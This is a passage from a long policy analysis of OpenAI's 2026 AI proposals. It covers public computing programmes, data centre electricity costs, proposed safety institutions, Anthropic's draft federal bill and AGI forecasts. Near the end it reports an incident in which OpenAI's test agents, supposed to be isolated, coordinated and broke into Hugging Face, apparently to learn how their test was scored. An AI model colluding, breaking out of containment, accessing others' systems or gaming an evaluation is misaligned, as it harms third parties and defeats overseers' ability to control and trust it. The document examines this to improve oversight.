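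The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American attempt to close this gap. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Since January 2024 a much smaller pilot has supported several hundred research projects, partly with donated equipment and services. Nvidia alone pledged $30 million. Even the full proposed budget is only about 0.5 per cent of the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres, so NAIRR could support independent research and teaching but not compete with the leading developers.

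California's equivalent, CalCompute, is still a plan. It first appeared in SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and Newsom vetoed, and returned in SB 53. That law requires a group of experts and officials to design the centre and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature provides the money. Researchers, start-ups and the companies that sold the state its chips would benefit most.

Altman suggested a third approach in a 2024 podcast. Under "universal basic compute", each person would receive a share of a future AI model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate to a cause such as cancer research. If a government set aside one million advanced AI chips for its 342 million residents, each person would get about 26 hours of one chip's time a year, worth about $51 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

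Most people have no use for 26 hours on an AI chip, so they would sell them, and the scheme would become a small basic income. The allotment would be worth more if computing power became the scarcest resource in the economy, which makes it a kind of insurance, like a public wealth fund. But chips wear out and become obsolete, so somebody would have to keep buying new ones. If the allotment worked only with one company's models, that company could reduce the allotment's value by raising prices or releasing a worse model. Cash would be more useful to most people, unless AI companies refused to sell computing power to the public at a reasonable price.

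### Help for small AI businesses

OpenAI also wants to help workers start businesses, with AI doing overhead work such as accounting, marketing and procurement. Salvaggio calls this "a product pitch, not a policy". He is right about the AI itself, which new businesses can already buy without government help. His objection is weaker against the proposed grants, model contracts and shared back offices. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Nicastro, thinks these could greatly help people put off by the paperwork of starting a business.

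The evidence on such help is discouraging. In the 2000s, the US Department of Labor randomly offered free business training to about half of more than 4,000 applicants. The training helped some unemployed people start businesses sooner but had no clear effect on business ownership or earnings after five years.

In an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave half of them an AI mentor based on GPT-4 and found no improvement in average performance. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. Today's models give better advice, but the result is a warning for a programme aimed at people who have just lost their jobs. A government could reduce the risk by also paying for human advisers and by letting businesses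 spend their grants on whatever they need, such as an accountant's services.

### What other governments have bought

Several governments have spent much more than the United States on computing power for outside users.

| Programme | Public money | Per resident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion over five years | Less than $1 | More than 38,000 chips to rent, some for under $1 an hour |
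| South Korea's 2025 chip purchase | About $1 billion | About $20 | About 13,000 advanced chips for companies and researchers |
| EU AI Factories and supercomputers | About €10 billion from 2021 to 2027 | About €22 | 19 sites selected, with free access for many small firms |

Most of India's chips belong to the private companies that supply them, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the rent for approved users. This is cheap and quick, and the suppliers bear the risk of the chips becoming obsolete. The budget also covers training, data and support for start-ups.

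South Korea has used some of its computing power for a contest to build a national AI model. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, partly because its model used a component from a Chinese one. The contest may produce a model that Korea controls, but most Korean businesses would probably care more about how well it works.

Chinese cities issue vouchers that cover part of a company's computing costs. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of them in 2025. Early that year, Chinese media reported that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing capacity was idle, partly because local governments had encouraged data centre construction in places with few customers.

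The United Arab Emirates chose to partner with OpenAI on a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) offers governments a customised ChatGPT for their citizens and help with building data centres. Such a partnership gives a country modern AI quickly, but makes it more dependent on an American company and on American export rules.

Most of these results count chips and sites, so they show that governments can obtain computing power but little about how much useful research or business it has produced. India's approach looks safest for a government unsure about demand, because it can stop paying the subsidy if few people want the chips.

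### Grid expansion as industrial policy

Of OpenAI's proposals, expanding the electricity grid is the closest to traditional industrial policy. The government would help a particular industry overcome a coordination failure, since a power line and the data centre it serves each depend on the other being built.

In OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, Lehane (2025) pointed out that one Midwestern transmission line had taken 13 years to complete. He also compared the 429 gigawatts of power capacity that China added in 2024 with America's 51. The comparison is less alarming than it looks, because much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their maximum, and because China has about four times as many people.

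OpenAI asked for faster permits, federal loans for transmission lines, and a national reserve of materials such as copper and aluminium. It also wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to cover grid equipment, AI servers and data centres. That credit is now worth 35 per cent of the investment, so taxpayers would contribute $175 billion if all of Stargate's $500 billion qualified.

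This is in tension with OpenAI's later promise that data centres would "pay their own way" for energy. A data centre could pay its whole electricity bill and still receive far more from taxpayers than it spent on the grid. A commentary in Bloomberg Government objects that data centres in states with Stargate sites already get long property-tax exemptions, cheap land and discounted electricity. Loans for a transmission line are easier to defend than a tax credit for AI servers, because homes and factories can use the line even if an AI company fails, while the tax credit mostly benefits the servers' owner.

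### How a data centre affects household bills

American regulators usually let an electricity company charge customers for the cost of its plants and lines, plus a profit for its investors. Suppose a company serves one million households that each use 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Its costs are $1.5 billion a year, so it charges 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and each household pays $1,500 a year.

A data centre then needs 4 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what a 500-megawatt site might use. The fuel costs $200 million a year. The company also spends $3 billion on a new power plant and line, which adds $300 million a year to its costs for the next 30 years.

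| Case | Data centre pays each year | Yearly bill per household |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | None | $1,500 |
| Everyone pays the same rate | $571 million | $1,429 |
| Same rate, but the plant and line cost $6 billion | $657 million | $1,643 |
| The data centre never opens | None | $1,800 |
| Special tariff covers the additional costs | $500 million | $1,500 |
| The data centre never opens, but has guaranteed payments for the plant and line | $300 million | $1,500 |

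Household bills can fall because the data centre helps pay for the existing grid. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) argues that rates should fall whenever sales grow faster than costs. He accuses some electricity companies of preventing this by setting rates with new costs but old sales figures. In the example, dividing the new total cost of $2 billion by the old sales of 10 billion kilowatt-hours would give a rate of 20 cents. At that rate, the company would collect $2.8 billion from its new sales of 14 billion kilowatt-hours, for a service that cost $2 billion.

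A special tariff puts large users in a separate class with its own prices and minimum payments. It protects households from the $1,643 and $1,800 bills, but if it covers only the costs the data centre adds, households also miss the $71 saving. Regulators could set the tariff slightly higher so that the data centre also helped pay for the existing grid.

Ohio's regulators approved such a tariff for the electricity company AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many of the earlier requests were speculative. But if a data centre closed after 12 years, other customers would have to pay for the remaining 18 years of a 30-year line.

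The economist Severin Borenstein writes in Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026) that having data centres pay their own way "isn't actually a simple solution". One difficulty is that a large new buyer can raise the market price of electricity for everyone. If the price rose by one cent per kilowatt-hour, each household in the example would pay $100 more a year, even though the data centre had paid for its own plant and line.

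### Have data centres raised bills?

Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, provides some of the best evidence. According to Marciniak, a 2024 study for the state legislature found that data centres were paying the full cost of their service. But it estimated that future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs, because the region would need more power plants and power lines and might have to pay more for energy. That forecast depends on how many data centres companies build.

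Prices have already risen in PJM, the regional electricity market that includes Virginia and serves about 67 million people. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. For 2025–26 the price it pays them for this rose about ninefold, and PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to existing and expected data centres. That is about $139 for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

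National figures are more reassuring. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases. In Broadband Breakfast's *Panel* (2026), industry speakers also argue that data centres can lower prices. These findings are compatible with price rises, because extra demand lowers prices while the grid has spare capacity and raises them once capacity runs short. The national study mostly covers years before the largest AI data centres opened, so it is a weak guide to the next five years.

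Shortages of grid capacity can delay new housing as well as raise bills. In parts of West London, where data centres had taken up much of the local capacity, electricity companies warned some housing developers in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Ireland's data centres used 22 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2015. Irish regulators now require new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand.

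### Who had agreed to pay by late 2026?

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, according to International Energy Agency figures that Marciniak cites. The agency expects this consumption to more than double by 2030. Data centres also run services such as video streaming and online banking, so AI accounts for only part of it.

On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" enough new power for their data centres, and to pay for it whether or not they used it. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* points out that the pledge has no penalties, independent audits or agreed way to calculate what each company owes. Mondaq's *White House's "BYOG" Policy Creates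 Opportunities* adds that companies promised to pay only for upgrades their own data centres require. If a new line served both a data centre and a growing suburb, the company could dispute whether its data centre had made the line necessary.

Outsiders would also need data to check whether companies kept their promises. Nemitz cites a press investigation which found that Microsoft and an industry group had secured a provision in EU law blocking public access to information about data centres' environmental impact.

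Buntz (2026), in *White House wins pledge from tech firms*, reports that the developers of 46 planned data centres, with about 30 per cent of all planned American data-centre capacity, intend to supply their own electricity instead of relying on the grid. People living near the data centres would not have to pay for new power lines, but the developers would still compete with ordinary power companies for gas and turbines.

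In September the House of Representatives voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make the largest electricity users pay for the upgrades they need. Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) supports the principle for anyone using at least 100 megawatts, but objects to singling out data centres. The objection is reasonable, since a line costs the same whether it serves a data centre or an aluminium smelter. According to Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026), analysts expected the bill mainly to reinforce what states were already doing with special tariffs, and thought the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the midterm elections.

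Texas has had so many requests for power that it paused grid approvals in 2026. Developers often request power in several places for a single data centre, so a pause gives planners time to work out which projects are real, but it also delays those projects. A 2025 state law already requires the largest new users to disclose duplicate requests and lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency.

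Flexible data centres could reduce the need for new power plants and lines. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent, making the cuts when the grid was under most strain. OpenAI says it designs its data centres to use less power at peak times, and has asked regulators to connect such sites sooner. Regulators could agree on condition that the grid operator, not the company, decides when to reduce the power.

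## Which public institutions would keep powerful AI systems safe?

In Texas, the grid operator can cut off a large data centre's electricity in an emergency, but no American agency has a power designed to stop a dangerous AI model running there. The safety half of OpenAI's April paper lists institutions that might fill this gap, and *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which the company published in June, adds detail on testing and audits. How well these institutions worked would depend mainly on what their staff could see inside an AI company and what they could do about any danger they found.

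### A stronger CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department and tests models that companies choose to share. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, have its director report to a cabinet member, and let it hire quickly at competitive salaries. Other agencies would lend it staff and classified data on hacking and on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Once CAISI had enough experts, developers would have to let it test their most capable models before releasing them.

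CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest. Suppose five developers each release six covered models a year, 30 in total, and CAISI has three teams that each need six weeks per model. The teams could test 26 models a year, so four would reach customers untested. The institute suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, though this would also fail if CAISI were always short of testers.

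A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year. At $500,000 per person for pay, computing and secure offices, that would cover 200 people, probably enough to test the systems of a handful of developers. Hiring those people would be harder than funding them, because most people with the right experience work or have worked for an AI company. The institute therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before testers return to the industry, neither of which is in OpenAI's blueprint.

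OpenAI also wants CAISI to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no agreed way to measure this, so CAISI would devise one with the developers, using figures they supplied. That would give the developers influence over what counts as dangerous, which depends largely on how the measure is designed. The companies have to be involved because they have most of the expertise, but CAISI could publish its methods, ask outsiders to check them and keep the final say.

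A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test powerful AI systems. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers could not deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations unless they took part in the tests, and officials could demand the model's code, training data and weights. The department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has the classified computers and cleared staff that CAISI would have to borrow. But only Congress could approve a new threshold, and more efficient training methods might produce dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations long before Congress voted.

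The Competitive Enterprise Institute opposes all new AI institutions. It argues that regulators of communications, aviation and electricity made those industries rigid, and cites the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline as an example of the resulting fragility. The example is poor because federal cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines were voluntary until after that attack. The institute's objection to standards boards and public-private partnerships is stronger, because these can favour large firms that have staff to send to the meetings.

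### The government's improvised power to stop a model

The US government has already taken two models off the market without any of these laws. On 2 June 2026, a White House executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their models before release. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, calls the arrangement "not-so 'voluntary'" because the government can threaten companies with export controls.

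Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and customers regained access the next day.

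This shows that the government can act within days, but export law is poorly suited to keeping AI safe. It controls whether people abroad and foreign nationals in the country may use a technology. It doesn't set a safety standard that developers could meet in advance, and it might not cover a model that was dangerous when used by Americans. A legal power designed for AI safety could be just as fast and much more predictable.

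### Who would audit the developers?

OpenAI wants large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. Separately, assessors certified by CAISI would examine what pre-release tests can miss, such as powerful models that a company uses only internally.

An auditor who depends on a company for fees has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to pay for their own pollution audits. For about half of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of the readings checked again. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. Auditing an AI model is harder than measuring pollution, and an honest auditor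 could still misjudge whether a model would help someone make a virus.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) suggests similar safeguards. A common industry fund could pay evaluators, and the government could rate them and randomly assign the highest-rated ones in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would read an AI company's full risk report, use its most capable models, and publish their opinion of whether the report's conclusions and deletions were justified.

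Hardly anyone is qualified to audit frontier AI developers yet. The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether private auditors should do this work. Certified private assessors are useful when officials have too many companies to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government inspectors could probably start sooner, and their income wouldn't depend on the companies. But government inspectors would be more exposed to pressure from a president who disliked a particular developer, which is a reason to give outside evaluators some role.

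Two of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September concern AI certification and auditing. As first written, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then have had some protection from lawsuits. That protection would make a lenient certifier much more valuable to companies. OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket protection of this kind, and Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal rules should not shield a company from liability.

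### Which incidents would companies have to report?

OpenAI's April proposal on near misses resembles a system American aviation has used since 1976. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish them. NASA can use the reports to identify hazards, such as a confusing runway, before they cause a collision.

OpenAI's June blueprint would require companies to report "critical safety incidents involving deployed models", which leaves out alarming behavior during training or testing. Anthropic's framework is broader in that respect, but it defines loss of control to include only cases that kill or injure someone. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might therefore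 fall into neither category.

Legislators could easily spend years on such definitions. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. An AI law could avoid some of this delay by listing a few plain cases, such as any in which a model accesses somebody else's system without authorisation.

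The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident. Anthropic's framework sets the same limit, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. But either deadline starts only when the company notices the incident or has good reason to suspect it, so a developer with poor monitoring could comply with the law and report nothing.

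### Containing a model already in circulation

Reporting also requires the developer to see what its model is doing, which it cannot do once someone has published the weights. OpenAI's containment playbooks would have to deal with copies that nobody can recall. Websites could remove the files and cloud companies could refuse to run them, which would slow careless users but not a determined group with its own hardware. Most of the work would therefore go into protecting likely targets, for example by warning hospitals about a weakness the model can exploit.

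Anthropic's framework calls for disease surveillance, medical stockpiles and better-protected infrastructure. It notes that these take years to build, so the work has to start before an emergency. These measures would also help against an ordinary epidemic or a human hacker, so the money would be well spent even if no model ever escaped.

Representative Ted Lieu's bill of July 2026 covers the easier case, in which the developer still controls the model. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that companies would have to tell the government about incidents and prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. The stages are useful because a hospital that relies on a model may need a few hours to switch to something else, but a shutdown plan would not stop anyone from running stolen copies.

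More than two dozen US House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The caucus plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. It could inform Congress quickly, but it has no investigators and cannot give anyone orders.

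### Limits on governments and companies

OpenAI wants "clear rules for how governments can and cannot use AI". The Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomes this, and thinks misuse by governments is a bigger threat than misuse by companies. It complains that OpenAI's other proposals would give the government more reasons to use AI and more influence over it. A strong CAISI would give officials detailed knowledge of the most capable models, so limits on how the government uses those models should come at the same time as the new agency.

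The European Union already bans some government uses of AI, including social scoring, and restricts live facial recognition by the police. In the United States, some limits on government use have come from companies' contracts. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then banned the company from Pentagon work, and Anthropic sued. A law would apply to every supplier, but a contract protects citizens only while the supplier is willing to lose the government's business, and the government can usually find another supplier with fewer restrictions.

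OpenAI recommends that AI companies become public benefit corporations, as it did in 2025. Under Delaware law, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both registered, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose, and these shareholders often gain most from profit. A company can also give up the status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024.

Both companies have added further controls. A non-profit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and its safety committee can halt a model's release. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose a majority of the board. These controls are stronger than the corporate form alone, but they rely on a few people resisting colleagues and investors when a lot of money is at stake.

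Salvaggio recalls that OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on the safety of superintelligence. The team received 1 to 2 per cent, on ageing hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it. An outside auditor could have checked the promise with a single figure, the team's share of computing power, so company governance and audits work better together than separately.

### Public input and international cooperation

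Developers have tried gathering public input on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules. About half of the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world in 2025 and changed parts of its specification for model behaviour.

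These exercises show that a company can turn public opinion into training rules without much difficulty. The companies chose the questions, though, and could ignore any answer they disliked. A public body could give the process more authority by selecting participants at random and requiring developers to publicly explain why they rejected a recommendation. It should probably not let a majority set every rule, since users with minority religious or political views would have to live with the results.

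An international network of AI institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The members have since jointly tested models in several languages, which spares small countries from building their own laboratories. But the network launched without China, and it cannot inspect developers or give them orders. To respond to crises, as OpenAI proposes, it would need secure communications, staff on call and prior agreement about what to share. A government might hesitate to tell the other members about a weakness that its own intelligence agencies were exploiting.

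### What the law required by late 2026

Several of OpenAI's institutions have counterparts in law, though most of the duties involve publishing and reporting.

| Measure | Who is covered | Main duties | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
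| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties normally starting at 10^25 operations | Test for and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
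| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

OpenAI treats Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws as three versions of a common approach, which it says Congress should adopt and build on.

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Its fines can also be much larger than California's. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, whereas California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity than about California's fine.

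The White House accord partly overlaps with OpenAI's audit proposal. The Associated Press reported that President Trump described the accord as a way for companies to "self-police". He also called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It might still be useful if the external auditors published their findings, since Congress could then see which promises were practical enough to make compulsory.

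The Institute for Security and Technology warns that OpenAI's proposed federal law could replace state laws before the federal safeguards are ready. Congress can override SB 53 in a day, but CAISI's tests, the auditors and the measures of AI self-improvement would take years to develop. During those years, companies could face weaker rules than they do now. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state law in force until its federal replacement was operating.

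### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its draft of a federal law. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish the results and bring in independent evaluators. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented proposals from the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The framework covers companies that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

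Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. The companies could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model, but could not suspend it alone.

The judge could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

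Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that neither AI-powered fraud nor a model likely to kill only a few people would meet the bill's threshold. The word "imminent" may exclude more cases. A model that could guide a terrorist group through a year of work on a virus is extremely dangerous, but a judge might not consider the danger imminent until the year was nearly over.

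*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes several critics of the draft. One of them, Nathan Calvin of Encode, thinks it would leave people less protected than existing law does. To have a model suspended, the government would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin also believes the draft would stop states from enforcing court orders to suspend a model.

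Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had offered. He liked its rules on auditors' access to information. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, which would let the government halt dangerous deployments and write detailed rules. He was also surprised that auditors would not need a licence. Unlicensed auditors could compete for business by offering the least demanding audit.

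Bullock suggested a sympathetic reason for the weak shutdown power: a president could use a stronger one against a company he disliked. Anthropic has good reason to fear this after its dispute with the Pentagon and the export order in June. The argument also serves Anthropic's interests, since the company would rather not have its models suspended.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that the company would revise the section on state laws to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He agreed that the bar for blocking "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said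 the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers, though press reports say it would prohibit any other agency from suspending a model.

Cimino defended the harm threshold by pointing out that it came from California law. That law, SB 53, uses the same figures to define the catastrophes that developers must plan for, so a high number leaves out smaller dangers. Anthropic's draft also uses them to determine when a court may intervene, which means the government has to wait if the number is high.

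The draft is weaker than Anthropic's framework in some respects. The framework includes a fourth category of risk, AI that automates research in ways that make the other dangers worse, and suggests exploring licences for evaluators. It also says Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. By that standard, the draft should not override state laws.

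Congress had passed no federal AI safety law by 1 December. Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, which would avoid most of the objections to Anthropic's approach. The bill has a better chance than it did in the summer because Democrats will control both chambers from January. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

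### Would any of this have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion?

An incident in July 2026 provides a practical test of these proposals. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

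OpenAI published an investigation on 26 August, and so did METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. No law entitled METR or Redwood to OpenAI's records, so both depended on the company's cooperation.

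A CAISI test before release would have come too late, because the agents were still in internal testing. A court order under Anthropic's draft would not have been available either, because nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the attack was over by the time OpenAI understood what had happened.

Incident reporting would have affected the response to the attack more than the attack itself. OpenAI's June blueprint would not have required a report, since it covered only deployed models. Thezvi argues that Anthropic's draft would not have covered the incident either, because of its harm threshold. Thezvi is right about blocking, but Cimino says the draft requires companies to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems. Even so, the time limit for reporting would have started only when OpenAI discovered what its agents had done. A shared emergency contact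 might have helped sooner, since Hugging Face knew about the intrusion at least four days before OpenAI recognised its part in it.

Independent inspection of how companies run their internal tests is the proposal most likely to have prevented the attack. An inspector who tried to pass a message between two supposedly isolated agents might have found the problem before the evaluation began. An annual audit could still have missed the problem if OpenAI had built the test after the auditor left. Developers would therefore also need to monitor their agents continuously and stop a test automatically when an agent reached an outside system.

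Eight states have sued OpenAI rather than wait for a new institution. They want a court order barring the company from further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If Calvin's reading of Anthropic's draft is correct, the draft could prevent states from enforcing such an order even if they won.

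## Should governments act now, wait for evidence or slow AI development?

The eight states suing OpenAI are trying to halt some AI development through the courts. Some people would instead let it continue while governments prepare, and others would wait for clearer evidence before changing much. The best choice depends partly on when AI will be able to do most human work, and forecasters' estimates of that differ by decades.

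### How far apart are the forecasts?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviews the main forecasts. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised. The report says that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, published much later dates. The table compares these dates with a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

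| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Reach AGI | About 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Automate all labour | 2116 |

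Differing definitions explain some of the gap. The AI researchers' two answers are 69 years apart, although a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do their jobs. Rewording a question can move the answer by another 10 to 15 years. But Sarma and colleagues find that people who use the same definition and data still disagree. They differ over whether current methods will keep improving, how quickly businesses will adopt AI, and how much AI will speed up its own development.

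Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because it has not arrived yet. A review of 95 older predictions found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from forecasts that had already failed. Surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards earlier arrival, and this shift is more informative than any single date. The Forecasting Research Institute also thinks, based on recent benchmark results, that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

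Even the slower forecasts imply a large chance of disruption within a working life. The institute's panel put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 80 per cent, and the chance of it arriving by 2050, if it arrived at all, at 50 per cent. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, when someone aged 40 today would still be too young for a full Social Security pension.

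### The case for acting early

*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for building government capacity early, assumes that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, that its capabilities are very uncertain, and that governments will inevitably have to oversee it because it is so important to national security. If these assumptions are right, the remaining question is how long governments need to prepare.

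Governments probably need years to prepare. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits require a lot of legislative and administrative work. A government that started after millions of people had lost their jobs would leave them without help when they needed it most.

One objection to acting now is that a superintelligent AI could design better institutions than people can, so governments should concentrate on making it safe and leave other preparations until later. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, accepts this for some problems. For example, there is little point in expanding the manual search for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster.

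MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a government, and would then control the superintelligence that came later. More intelligence would also do little to shorten a term of office, and might not speed up a treaty negotiation much.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose five AI companies each have a 20 per cent chance of winning almost all the industry's profits. Each might prefer a guaranteed fifth to a one-in-five chance of everything, so all five could agree now to share. Once one company has won, it has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this reasoning to the United States and China, but it also suggests that a public wealth fund would be easier to agree on before anyone has made a fortune from AI.

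### Could citizens lose their leverage?

Another reason to act early is that ordinary people may have less power later. Governments pay for schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay taxes, run the civil service and serve in the army. If AI did most of this work, a government could collect its revenue from a few AI companies and would have less financial reason to invest in its citizens' education or health. People could no longer press the government for a share of the wealth by withholding their labour.

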